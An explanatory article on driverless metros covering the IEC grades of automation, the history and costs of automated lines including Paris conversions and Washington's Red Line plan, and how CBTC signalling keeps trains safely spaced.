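# Driverless metros, the grades of automation, and what a closed environment contributes to safe autonomy

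## What is a driverless metro, and what do the grades of automation measure?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains run without a person at the controls. Some lines still have a member of staff on board to look after doors and emergencies, while others run with no staff on board. The trains run on an exclusive guideway, track the operator reserves for its own trains and protects against entry by others. The industry classifies driverless and conventional railways by grade of automation (GoA), a scale from 0 to 4 based on which functions of running a train are handled by staff and which by technical systems.

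One trip between two stations involves most of those functions. We can follow it step by step using the conditions that Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets for passenger trains without staff in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

The train stands at a platform with its doors open. Many driverless metro platforms have platform screen doors, barriers along the edge with doors that open only when a train has stopped in the right place. The train and platform doors close together. If something blocks one of them, the doors stop closing and open again. After a set number of failed attempts, an alarm goes to the operations control centre (OCC), where staff supervise the trains, speak to passengers and handle faults remotely. The signalling may already have authorised the train to leave, but the train cannot move until the system confirms that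 no emergency alarm is active, every door is shut and secure, and there is no obstacle at the platform edge or on the track ahead.

Two systems control the train between stations. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates, brakes and stops the train. Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and safe distances, whether a person or ATO is driving. IEC (2023), a draft standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, treats keeping a train within a set tolerance of a target speed as ordinary control, and commanding the emergency brakes when the train exceeds its limit as safety-related control. ATO therefore relies on ATP for safety. On European main lines, according to ERA (2024), the EU's railway agency, ATO can drive a train only where the protection system is guaranteeing its safe movement.

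At the next platform the doors stay shut until the train has stopped in the right place with its brakes on and the on-board system has confirmed that it is safe to open them. On a conventional line, a driver would have obeyed the signals, checked the doors and the platform edge, started the train, kept to the speed limit, watched the track for people and objects, stopped at the mark, and let the passengers out. The driver would also have put the train into service that morning, noticed smoke or a fault along the way, and taken charge if something went wrong.

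### The grades, function by function

IEC 62267, the IEC's 2009 standard on the safety of driverless and unattended urban lines, gives a full list of these jobs as twelve functions. SIST (2010), the Slovenian standards institute, issued the European version. In the table below, "staff" means operations staff are responsible for a function, and "system" means a technical system carries it out.

| Function | GoA0, on-sight | GoA1, non-automated | GoA2, semi-automated | GoA3, driverless (DTO) | GoA4, unattended (UTO) |
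|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe separation of trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Preventing collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
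| Preventing collisions with persons | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Preventing injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Safe starting conditions | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains in and out of operation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
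| Supervising the status of the train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Diagnostics, detecting fire, smoke and derailment, handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or staff in the OCC |

At GoA1, the system takes over setting safe routes and keeping trains apart, and it partly supervises speed. The driver still controls the power and the brakes. At GoA2, the system controls those too and fully supervises speed, so the driver's only remaining duty while the train is moving is to watch the track ahead. At GoA3, the system takes over that duty and must prevent collisions with obstacles and people. Either staff or the system can handle the tasks in the three rows on doors, gaps and starting. The step from GoA3 to GoA4 changes six of the twelve rows. These cover passengers getting on and off, trains entering and leaving service, and what happens when something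 breaks, and none of them concerns driving.

The version of the table in the Office of Rail and Road's guidance lists staff, not the system, as responsible for acceleration and braking at GoA2. This is almost certainly a copying error. *Semi-automated train operation* (2017), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, describes GoA2 as operation in which "acceleration and braking is automated", and if staff controlled both, GoA2 would hardly differ from GoA1.

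Short accounts of the scale tend to leave staff out of the bottom right cell. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for instance, includes emergency functions among those automated at GoA4, and the IEC's own vocabulary, in Electropedia's *unattended train operation* (2017), makes "all functions" the responsibility of the technical system. The table is closer to how such railways work, because a railway with unattended trains still relies on staff. Under the British principles, if obstacle detection stops an unattended train between stations, only an authorised and competent person may let it continue, and that person must first record the suspected cause and how it was resolved. When a train reports a safety-critical fault, controllers also decide whether to withdraw it at the next opportunity or stop it at once and fetch the passengers.

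### Two hard cases

A GoA2 train isn't driverless under the IEC's definition, though a passenger might reasonably call it that when it starts, runs and stops by itself and the driver seems only to close the doors. The railway still relies on the driver to watch the track from the front cabin and stop the train if there is a hazard, such as someone falling from the next platform. That duty decides the grade, even if no such hazard occurs for ten years.

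Who operates the doors is a poor guide to a line's grade. At GoA2, platform staff may be responsible for safe departure, so the driver doesn't necessarily operate the doors. At GoA3, according to Electropedia, safe departure "is either the responsibility of operations staff or of the technical system". Two lines can therefore have an employee pressing the same door button on the same kind of train and still belong to different grades, depending on whether that employee must also watch the track. To relieve a GoA2 driver of that duty, an operator must first assign it to something else. Some Japanese railways use an intermediate label, GoA2.5, for trains on which an attendant sits at the front, looks for obstacles and makes emergency stops, but does not otherwise drive.

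The other hard case is a GoA3 line with a roving attendant, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, where the attendant travels among the passengers and closes the doors. The railway opened in 1987, before the grades existed, and the Office of Rail and Road says it was designed to be capable of running unattended. It could technically operate at GoA4 if required. The same trains on the same track could therefore move up a grade if the operator changed its attendants' duties. A grade describes how a railway is run, which may be less automated than its equipment allows.

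Conversely, some metros with GoA4 lines put attendants on every train for reasons other than running it. The Community of Metros' *Research*, a note from a benchmarking group of metro operators, reports this practice and points out that the formal definitions assume anyone on board is needed to run the train. The vocabulary entry for GoA4 requires a train "without any operations staff on board", which would seem to exclude these lines, but they qualify under the function table because no function listed there depends on the attendant. The more useful test is probably whether the train may run when the attendant is absent. If it may, the attendant is there to serve passengers, and the line is GoA4 as far as its engineering is concerned. Checking whether a train has staff on board is therefore not enough to determine the line's grade.

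### What a grade leaves out

The IEC draft defines a grade as the result of "sharing responsibility for given basic functions of train operation between operations staff and system". The definition does not cover the track's surroundings or the quality of the machinery. The EU's railway agency (ERA) adopted this definition for main lines and removed the phrase "Urban Guided Transport", according to the agency's *Grade of Automation* (2023).

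This makes the scale easy to apply to different kinds of railway, but it also hides how much harder some tasks are to automate on an open line. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, studied a proposed GoA4 light-rail system in Berlin, then still hypothetical, focusing on front-facing cameras that would use machine learning to detect obstacles. On an enclosed metro, walls and platform screen doors keep most obstacles away before any camera would have to detect them. The table would still show "system" in the obstacle row for both railways. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) attributes the slow progress on open main lines largely to this difference, arguing that the problems of perception and assurance there "differ fundamentally" from those of fenced metros. ERA's requirements for main-line ATO are agreed only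 for GoA1 and GoA2. The agency includes those for GoA3 and GoA4 for information while development continues.

A driver also does things that the table doesn't list. The Office of Rail and Road mentions noticing track defects and severe weather, and responding to how people on the train behave. Nobody has to specify these tasks on a conventional line, because a person is there to do them, but the designer of an unattended line has to identify each one and find another way to cover it. The regulator expects the result to be at least as good as with a driver and signallers.

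A grade also does not certify that a line is safe. The grades are part of IEC 62290-1, a standard on the principles of urban train control. IEC (2006) was the first edition. The second, issued in its European version as SIST (2014), dropped the concept of "grade of line". The third, IEC (2025), was published in April 2025, and the significant changes it lists concern external equipment, such as train washing machines, rather than the grades. Much of the standard's purpose is commercial. A transport authority can use it in a request for proposals so that competing suppliers offer at least the same functions and, ideally, equipment that works together. According to the standard's introduction, terms such as "safe station departure" appear "without having performed any hazard analysis". A separate risk analysis of each line determines how safe its functions have to be. The IEC also states that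 it does not attest conformity itself and leaves that assessment to independent bodies.

IEC 62267 sets safety requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 only, and covers only what is needed to compensate for the missing driver or attendant. It replaced a provisional specification of 2005, and a Singapore standards catalogue still lists IEC (2009) as current. The standard applies only to trains that run on an exclusive guideway. Unless a transport authority specifically asks for it, the standard does not apply to main-line and intercity services, cable-driven systems, vehicles that steer by optical or magnetic sensors, or people movers that stay inside an airport or a shopping centre. Anyone who proposes a GoA4 main-line train can therefore use the grade, but the safety standard written for that grade on metros does not apply by default.

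IEC 62267 lists foreseeable hazardous situations and possible safeguards against them, but it does not approve any system, even within its scope. According to the introduction in SIST's edition, the standard "does not and could not prescribe" a means certain to work. The railway and its regulator have to analyse the particular line and decide which risks they will tolerate.

### Automation and autonomy

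*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) concludes that most driverless trains of the time "have almost no autonomy", though people often describe GoA4 trains as autonomous. The paper reserves that word for systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. These trains keep to fixed timetables and fixed distances, and a human operator supervises them tightly.

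Fisher and colleagues use the airport people mover as their example, which is about the easiest case. They find underground trains more interesting, since some of these share tracks with conventional trains and have to decide when to advance and at what speed. These decisions are modest, because ATP already limits how far and how fast the train may go, and the rails fix its route. Fisher and colleagues rate the scope of a train's autonomy as low to medium because its surroundings constrain what it can do.

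They distinguish a system's level of autonomy from its scope, and this distinction explains what the grades miss. The level is how far a system can do its job without a person ready to step in, and the scope is how much the job includes. A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids the furniture may need no help, and a model that also plans its cleaning around the household's day has a wider scope at the same level. Widening the scope can lower the level, because it brings in tasks that the machine cannot yet do alone. In their comparison, full autonomy is the eventual aim for both driverless trains and self-driving cars, but cars have a wider scope, more complex decisions and less regulation. Personal assistant agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, had the widest scope of the three, the most complex decisions and the least regulation. These are rough judgements from 2020,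 but the ordering is plausible.

The GoA scale measures something like the level but not the scope, so a metro can reach the top grade while performing a very narrow task. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction. It notes that driverless rail travel is not new, but has required a controlled environment, new infrastructure and new trains. Newer "autonomous train" projects aim to operate in open surroundings, where detecting obstacles becomes mandatory.

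Some railway engineers would like the scale to show the difference. Tang Tao of Beijing Jiaotong University has proposed a classification called Fully Autonomous Operation, which divides GoA3 and GoA4 into three further categories. Hunter and colleagues explain that each category sets out which real-time driving tasks the train performs and relates them to an operational design domain, the specified conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. Both ideas come from the standard for automated road vehicles, whose surroundings vary too much to be left unstated.

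A train with more autonomy in this sense would set its own movement authority, the point up to which it may run. In today's metros, trackside equipment or the control centre issues this authority. Fisher and colleagues describe research into such a train, which would need to determine its own position safely, communicate reliably with other trains and establish for itself that none stood in its way. When they wrote, it was unclear how such a train could win official approval.

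## How did driverless metros spread, and why do many lines keep drivers?

The first railway to run without drivers in daily service was London's Post Office Railway, which opened in 1927 and carried mail through a small tunnel under the city. Staff at its stations controlled the trains by switching the current in the track on and off, and a train stopped when it reached a section without current. Driverless metros came about half a century later, although some histories date them from this line. The railway had no passengers who could fall off platforms, get caught in doors or need rescuing from a stalled train, so the Post Office could automate the movement of its trains and ignore most of the other functions in the GoA table.

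### From automatic driving to driverless networks

Passengers rode on automatically driven trains long before any metro removed the driver. Paris ran automatic trains on a short shuttle line from 1952 to 1956, and Barcelona and Tokyo tried them on working metro lines in the early 1960s. London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was the first full-size metro line designed for automatic driving. The operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train drove itself to the next station, an arrangement now classed as GoA2.

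Airports were the first to do without drivers. Driverless shuttles opened at Tampa in 1971 and Seattle in 1973, according to the timeline in the *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025), which the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) drew up for automating its own metro. These were small systems with simple layouts. Kobe's Port Island Line in Japan opened in 1981 with similar rubber-tyred vehicles, but it served a district of a city. Some later lists classify it as GoA3 and others as GoA4, since the scale did not exist when the line opened.

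Lille followed in 1983 with the VAL, short for *véhicule automatique léger*, which ran underground through a city centre and had platform screen doors at its stations. It also changed the economics of running a metro, because an operator that pays a driver for each train saves money by running long trains less often. Without drivers, an operator can run short trains often, and short trains need only short stations. Montreal's REM, a driverless network whose first section opened in 2023, takes the same approach. Its stations are about 250 feet long, compared with 500 feet on the city's older metro, according to WMATA.

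Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened at the end of 1985, had no platform doors and relied on sensors to detect people on the track. It also used an early form of communications-based train control (CBTC), signalling in which trains continuously report their positions and receive their limits by data link.

Driverless trains remained fairly small until 1998, when Paris opened Line 14, which WMATA describes as the world's first high-capacity automated line. Singapore followed with its North East Line in 2003, and the three lines it added by 2020 were also driverless. Dubai opened its first line in 2009. By the end of 2018, Singapore had 126 km of GoA4 line, Kuala Lumpur 97 km and Dubai 80 km, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2019) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), a body of operators, authorities and suppliers. Beijing did not open China's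 first fully automated line with domestic technology until December 2017.

### How much of the world's metro is driverless?

At the end of 2018, UITP counted 1,026 km of GoA4 line, or 7% of the world's metro length, on 64 lines in 42 cities. By 2023 the total had reached 1,686 km, or 9%, according to a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger summarised in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*.

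*Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, gives the latest figure for driverless metro lines: over 2,300 km in 2025, about 1,000 km of it in China. RATP Dev, part of the group that runs the Paris metro, sells its services as an operator of automated lines, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as the new standard. Still, growth of 600 km in two years is plausible, as Riyadh alone opened about 176 km of driverless metro between December 2024 and January 2025.

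The industry's forecasts are less trustworthy than its counts. In 2018 UITP expected another 2,000 km of driverless line within five years, but about 660 km were added. It also expected mainland China to have over 1,200 km by 2023, more than RATP Dev's figure for 2025. For 2030, UITP and Roland Berger forecast just over 3,400 km worldwide, while RATP Dev expects the present total to double to about 4,600 km. The lower forecast looks safer because UITP's earlier ones were too high.

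These totals are also a poor measure of how many trains run without staff on board, because UITP counts any line in passenger service that was designed to run that way.

A line equipped for driverless running can easily be mistaken for one that already runs without drivers. The Indian Express, citing unnamed sources, reports that India's Commissioner of Railway Safety has cleared Kolkata's Green Line for driverless running. But the metro's spokesman told the newspaper that staff were still testing "internal capabilities" and that driverless running would begin "at the right time, not immediately".

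The newspaper also describes Delhi's Magenta and Pink Lines as GoA4 lines that require no attendants, and Bengaluru's Yellow Line as unmanned, but it quotes neither operator. Delhi began running driverless trains on the Magenta Line in December 2020. Trains that require no attendant may still carry one, and only the operators can confirm whether theirs do. Until then, it is safer to count these lines as equipped for GoA4 than as unattended.

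### Converting a line built for drivers

Most metro lines were built for drivers, and few have been converted. UITP expected conversions to account for less than 7% of the growth in the total length of driverless lines up to 2028. Engineers can design a new line's doors, signalling and trains together and test them before the line opens. On an existing line, they have to replace each of these while the line is carrying passengers.

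Paris Line 1 is the best-known case of converting an existing line to driverless operation. It opened in 1900 and is the busiest line on the network. Its trains had run automatically since 1972 with a driver in the cab, so the change was from GoA2 to GoA4. RATP, the Paris operator, decided on the conversion in 2004 and finished it in 2012.

The work starts with the signalling. Engineers install the new system beside the old one, which must keep protecting trains until the changeover. Much of the testing can only happen on the line itself. RATP Dev points out that many metros run for close to 20 hours a day and maintenance crews need the remaining hours, so testing that takes up too much of that time can make the existing service less reliable. Operators therefore do as much testing as they can in factories and on separate tracks.

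The operator also has to replace or refit its trains. RATP bought new trains without cabs for Line 1 and moved the existing ones to Line 4. An operator with a young fleet may prefer to refit it, as Washington intends to do with some of its cars. The choice depends heavily on timing, because a line whose signals and trains are wearing out together has to pay for replacements anyway. UITP noted that more than 140 metro lines from the 1970s and 1980s were reaching that point.

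Platform doors have to be installed station by station, and the old platform edge may be too weak to carry them. In Washington, builders would replace the granite edge and its lights with a new concrete edge, according to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026). On Line 1, RATP installed the doors while drivers were still running the trains.

Then crewed and uncrewed trains share the line. This lasted from November 2011 to December 2012 on Line 1, and from September 2022 to December 2023 on Line 4, which RATP converted next. During this period, controllers have to handle two kinds of train and changing procedures, and depot staff have to learn which areas are no longer safe to walk through because trains there move by themselves. The advantage is that a fault in the new equipment affects only some of the trains.

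The alternative is to switch every train at once. RATP did this when it replaced the ageing automatic system on Line 14, which had never had drivers. It first replaced the whole fleet with trains that could run under either system. The programme included 2,500 hours of testing.

Finally, the drivers need other work. RATP Dev recommends telling them before the project starts what that work will be. Its suggestions include supervisory posts, maintenance, customer service, transfers to other lines and arrangements timed to retirement. Finding other work for drivers is easier in Paris, where other lines still need them, than it would be in a city with a single line.

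Other cities have done some of these steps differently. Nuremberg, which finished its conversion before Paris, ran a new line's driverless trains among an old line's crewed trains on a shared section, and used track sensors instead of platform doors. Madrid is closing sections of its busiest line, the circular Line 6, to finish the work in about two years. WMATA's update gives July 2027 as the date for its move to GoA4.

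The reported results in Paris are good. RATP Dev says that on Line 4, peak service rose from 91% to 102% of what was scheduled, and trespassing incidents fell to zero in 2024. WMATA's plan credits the Paris conversions with raising punctuality from 79% to 98%. Both sets of figures come from bodies with a stake in automation. The conversions also brought new trains, new signals and platforms closed off from the tracks, so the figures can't isolate the effect of removing drivers.

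A failed automation project left Helsinki's metro with shorter trains. In 2008 the city ordered driverless equipment from Siemens for its existing metro and a western extension. Planners gave the extension's stations shorter platforms before the new signalling system worked, because automated trains would run closer together and could therefore be shorter. The project fell behind amid disputes over cost, and the city abandoned it in 2015. The extension opened in 2017 with drivers, but the short platforms had already been built, so trains that use it have to be shorter than the old stations would allow.

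### Washington's Red Line

The United States has built driverless airport shuttles since the 1970s but has never converted a metro line to driverless operation. Washington may be the first city to do so. Its trains drove themselves, with an operator in the cab, from the metro's opening in 1976 until the Fort Totten collision of 2009. The transit agency, WMATA, then returned to manual driving until December 2024, when it began restoring automatic driving, first on the Red Line.

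On 23 April 2026 the authority's board passed a resolution backing a plan to automate the whole network, beginning with the Red Line. The resolution, in WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026), endorses the Red Line project as a first phase, lets staff spend money on developing it and authorises them to seek entry to a federal grant programme. News reports described this as approval of a $913 million project, but staff must return to the board for approval of the preferred design and of each later stage of the grant process.

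The $913 million in the capital programme covers only the six years to 2032. WMATA's June *Rail Modernization Quarterly Update* (2026) puts the rough total at $1.6 billion and says the authority will ask the federal government for up to 60% of it. The December 2025 business case had assumed 40%. Applicants seek grants for more projects than the federal programme can fund.

Some of the design is also undecided. In June the plan was for platform doors at 20 of the line's 27 stations, and possibly all of them. In July a panel of staff from the Copenhagen, London, Madrid and Honolulu systems supported the aim of GoA4 and advised WMATA to work out what doors at all 27 stations would cost. It also asked for a plan to manage disruption during construction and an assessment of the new jobs and skills GoA4 would require. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated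 Rail* (2026) describes doors at all 27 stations as settled, but WMATA's own papers do not.

Reports also give different dates. In April, Washingtonian's *DC's Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains* gave 2032 as the earliest date for completion. In October, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, gave 2033 as the earliest year for trains with nobody in the cab. Streetsblog USA reported in November that installation would run from 2030 to 2034. It also said the operator would become an attendant among the passengers, which would make the Red Line a GoA3 service on GoA4 equipment, at least at first.

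Elsewhere in the country, Honolulu has run an elevated driverless line since 2023 and extended it in 2025. Los Angeles is studying a driverless line under the Santa Monica Mountains. Jacksonville, in Florida, is about to halt its small driverless system indefinitely because of budget cuts, so running without drivers evidently did not make it affordable.

### Is removing the driver worth the money?

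WMATA's business case gives separate estimates of what new signalling would achieve with a driver still in the cab and what full automation would add. WMATA made these estimates for its own network, and it is arguing for the project.

| Benefit | Share from CBTC alone | Share added by full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 72% | 28% |
| Reliability | 55% | 45% |
| Efficiency | 16% | 84% |
| Safety | 5% | 95% |

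As the capacity row shows, a metro can get most of the way to the highest train frequencies by replacing its signals while keeping its drivers. This weakens the most common argument for driverless trains, that they can run closer together. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) found that automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, or one every 86 seconds. The Victoria line runs 36 an hour with an operator in every cab, and Washington's target is 30 or more, up from a maximum of 24.

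Platform doors may offset some of the time that automation saves. Barron, Canavan and colleagues, in *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, used data from 33 metro systems and found that the doors added between 4 and 15 seconds to each stop, because they take time to open and close and passengers board more slowly. A round trip on the Red Line has 50 intermediate stops, so the doors would add roughly 3 to 12 minutes if delays there fell in the same range. WMATA expects full automation to shorten the round trip from 126 minutes with CBTC alone to 118. Unless that estimate already allows for the doors, they could cancel much or all of the gain.

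Platform doors and automation can also save time. Trains can enter a crowded station faster when a barrier protects the people on the platform, and *Max-plus modeling of traffic on passenger railway lines with a junction* (2020) describes stops on automated lines as shorter and more punctual. This is compatible with the extra doors slowing each stop, since a computer may dispatch trains more promptly. The net effect will differ from line to line.

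Energy is a weaker argument for removing drivers than suppliers suggest. In RATP Dev's study, a Siemens director estimates that automation saves around 15 to 20% of energy. WMATA expects to cut its traction power by up to 15%, but attributes this to the signalling. Power makes up about a fifth of WMATA's variable costs, so the saving would reduce those costs by up to about 3%.

The safety row is slightly misleading because much of the benefit the table credits to automation comes from platform doors, which WMATA expects to cut deaths and trespassing by 80 to 100%. The doors would work just as well with a driver on the train, and WMATA itself says they have benefits of their own. The best reasons to combine the two projects are practical. A line that is going to remove its drivers needs some protection at the platform edge, and installing everything together is cheaper and less disruptive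 than doing the work in two stages.

Removing the driver does make a difference to efficiency. WMATA estimates that full automation would reduce the cost of adding train service by up to 41%, compared with 4% for new signalling alone. These figures apply to the cost of running extra trains, not the whole metro, and the saving grows with the amount of service added. A city that adds trains to run one every three minutes at ten in the evening would therefore gain much more than one that keeps its present timetable.

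The capital cost is large by comparison. Converting the Red Line with doors at every station would cost about $1.8 billion on the December estimate, compared with $0.9 to 1.1 billion for signalling alone. Across the whole network, the doors account for $2.1 billion of a $5.4 billion total in 2025 prices. All the savings and new fare revenue that WMATA lists for the Red Line, from signalling and automation together, add up to at most $43 million a year. At that rate, recovering $1.8 billion would take about 40 years, before inflation.

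The authority nevertheless calculates that signalling would pay for itself in eight years and that automation would add only three more years. This calculation includes the value of passengers' time and of lives saved, and these benefits to the region make up about three-quarters of the total. Counting them is normal for public works and may well justify the project, but it means that the case depends mainly on faster journeys and fewer deaths, and only in small part on wages. WMATA estimates that a conversion would cost $40 million to $50 million a mile, compared with $800 million to $1 billion for a new line.

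Little independent evidence exists on staffing costs. Cohen and colleagues collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews with metro operators, and described evidence on the financial and service effects of unattended trains as scarce. They found signs of better reliability but called the data limited. WMATA's 41% figure is a projection. An operator that puts attendants on its driverless trains also loses part of any saving on drivers.

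Reliability and labour are harder to separate than the table suggests. RATP Dev lists "independence from driver availability" among the advantages of automation. A controller can add trains after a football match without finding drivers, and a driver's illness doesn't cancel a departure. A drivers' strike need not stop the line either. Paris kept Lines 1 and 14 running during the transport strikes of December 2019 while most of the metro was shut. Managers count this as resilience, but a union can fairly see it as the loss of its strongest means of bargaining.

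The unions' public case against automation is about safety. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union and a former New York subway worker, told the Associated Press that automation was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He argues that passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified third rail. This is a serious objection on an old line with long tunnels and no walkway, but much less so on a new line designed for evacuation. Honolulu's project director, Vance Tsuda, replied that his system had had no crashes or injuries associated with automation, and that a person is more likely than a machine to dispatch a train with a door open. However, that record covers only three years on one new elevated line, so it is weak evidence about evacuating a tunnel under Washington.

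Samuelsen objects to trains with no staff aboard, but an attendant outside the driver's cab could also lead passengers out, as could staff stationed close enough to reach the train quickly. The more staff an operator keeps for emergencies, the less money it saves by converting the line, and that saving was part of the case for conversion. An operator that runs a GoA3 line with attendants gives up much of the saving but answers most of Samuelsen's objection. In RATP Dev's study, Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP recommends GoA3 as a possible step for older lines because it can avoid the high cost of platform doors.

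WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the authority will still need workers to maintain the track and respond to emergencies. WMATA has not yet made public how many of them would ride the trains. It expects to finish its future concept of operations, the document that sets out how the automated line would run, in November 2027.

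## How does an unattended train keep a safe distance and speed?

An unattended train keeps its distance and speed with much the same equipment as many trains that have drivers, because at GoA2 the system already handles both. For example, RATP intended Octys, a CBTC system it has been installing on Paris lines since 2010, for lines that keep their drivers. Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, worked through the Octys specifications to establish what prevents its trains from colliding or derailing. They classify it as GoA3, but GoA2 seems more accurate because a driver starts each train and takes over in emergencies.

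On a driverless metro line, the interlocking controls the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A computer on each train works out where the train is and enforces its speed limit. A computer beside the track, usually called the zone controller, decides how far each train in its area may go. The two computers exchange messages by radio, typically more than once a second, while the train is in service.

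### Setting the route

A train needs a route before it can leave. Either staff in the OCC or the software that runs the timetable requests one from the interlocking. The interlocking checks that the route doesn't conflict with another one in use, moves the points, locks them and clears the signal at the entrance. The points stay locked while a train occupies the track around them. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, gives a typical rule: if a train is moving towards a set of points and the signal is green, the points must not move.

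Octys spaces trains out on track that the interlocking has already protected, but it cannot move points. This let RATP add new computers to old lines without redesigning the interlocking.

Combining the two systems can be awkward, for example when the interlocking cancels a route in an emergency. The route's signal turns red, but it also turns red whenever a train passes it and enters the route. The zone controller's train positions are slightly uncertain and up to a few seconds old, so it may be unable to tell whether a train has just passed the red signal or is about to. Stopping the train every time would disrupt normal service, but never stopping it could let a train run onto points that the interlocking was about to release. Octys therefore waits before braking, but only for as long as the train could still stop before the interlocking frees the route. Déharbe and colleagues worked out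 the longest safe wait.

### Finding the trains

Traditional signalling divides a line into fixed sections, called blocks, and allows one train at a time into each. It needs equipment on the track to detect whether a block is empty.

The oldest way to detect a train is the track circuit, which sends a current from one rail to the other through a relay. When a train enters a section of track, called a block, its wheels and axles connect the rails. The current then bypasses the relay, and the block is marked as occupied. According to Network Rail's *Track circuits explained*, a broken rail or a blown fuse normally has the same effect, so the system holds other trains back from a block that may be empty. Rail Engineer's *Train detection* points out that a track circuit can therefore prove that a block is empty but can't prove that a train is there. The dangerous failure, in which an occupied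 block appears empty, is rare, but it caused the Fort Totten collision in Washington.

Axle counters are sensors at each end of a block that count the axles going in and coming out. If the two counts match, the block is clear. After a miscount or a loss of power, the block normally shows as occupied until staff confirm that it is empty and reset the counter. The reset is the weak point, because a block reset with a train inside would appear empty. Axle counters also can't detect a broken rail, which a track circuit often can.

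Under CBTC, each train reports its own position. It reads tags fixed to the track, looks up their locations on a stored map, and measures the distance travelled since the last tag by counting wheel turns. This measurement drifts. If a wheel had worn to 1% less than its recorded diameter, the train would overestimate its progress by 5 m over 500 m. Wheels also spin and slide, though designers can largely avoid that error by measuring on an axle with no motor or brake. The train has usually moved by the time its report arrives, so the system adds a margin to cover this delay and the measurement errors.

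A missing report is harder to handle than a failed track circuit, because track occupied by a train that has stopped reporting could be mistaken for empty track. The zone controller has to keep protecting the track where the train might be, and many lines keep track circuits or axle counters to help find it. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the part of the urban train-control standard that assigns functions to equipment, covers systems in which trains locate themselves and treats trackside detection as optional.

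Self-reporting also assumes that the train is still in one piece, because carriages that had broken away would not report. *Comparing Lazy Constraint Selection Strategies in Train Routing with Moving Block Control* (2024) explains that a train needs equipment to monitor whether it is intact before the railway can do without trackside detection. Such monitoring is easier on a metro, where trains run as fixed sets of cars, than on a freight line, where staff couple and uncouple wagons.

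Octys also uses train reports to work around failed track circuits. The interlocking treats a block as empty if either the track circuit or the zone controller's own tracking marks it as empty. This keeps trains moving, but the interlocking takes longer to register a real train. A track circuit's relay responds in about 200 milliseconds, and the zone controller needs extra time to process and send its messages. If the delay were too long, a short, fast train could leave one block before the interlocking had registered it in the next. The interlocking would briefly lose the train and might release the points in front of it. In simplified form, Déharbe and colleagues found that this cannot happen as long as

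T_max − T_min ≤ L / v

where T_max is the longest the interlocking can take to register a train entering a block, T_min is the shortest it can take to register that a train has left one, L is the length of the shortest train and v is the maximum speed. A 100 m train at 80 km/h covers its own length in 4.5 seconds, so on a line with those figures the two delays could differ by no more than that. Octys met the condition, but its specifications did not state it.

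### Deciding how far a train may go

With fixed blocks, a train must be able to stop before the start of the next occupied block, even if the train inside is about to leave it. A 300 m block can therefore waste up to 300 m of usable track. Shorter blocks waste less, but each one needs its own equipment.

Most lines with communications-based train control (CBTC) use moving blocks. The protected space around a train extends a margin behind its reported rear and moves with it. Le Rail (2021), a French railway magazine, gives the minimum spacing as the following train's braking distance plus a safety distance. This rule allows for the train ahead stopping instantly, which is impossible in normal braking but could happen if it hit something.

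The zone controller combines the train reports with information from the interlocking to work out which track is occupied. It sends each train a movement authority that ends short of the first danger, such as another train or a set of points that isn't locked. It assumes that the train in front is as far back, and the train behind as far forward, as the possible errors allow. According to Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model*, some railways must also allow for the front train setting off in the wrong direction, as a driverless train did in Yokohama in 2019.

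### The braking curve

The on-board ATP turns the movement authority into a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point on the track from which the train could still stop in time. The permitted speed falls as the train gets closer to the end of its authority. A simple formula for the distance the train needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2b) + e

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect, b the braking rate and e the possible error in position. The following figures are invented for illustration. The train is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 2 seconds, guaranteed braking of 1.0 m/s² and a position error of 10 m.

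| Part of the stop | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 22.2 × 2 | 44 m |
| Braking | 22.2² ÷ (2 × 1.0) | 247 m |
| Position error | | 10 m |
| Total | | 301 m |

The two seconds cover the time it takes ATP to detect the excess speed, cut the motors and build up the brakes. The formula assumes that the train holds a constant speed during that time, but engineers have to allow for worse conditions. In the model that Rail Engineer describes, a fault in ATO or the motors may have the train accelerating as hard as it can when ATP intervenes. If our train accelerated at 1.0 m/s² for the full two seconds, it would need about 350 m to stop.

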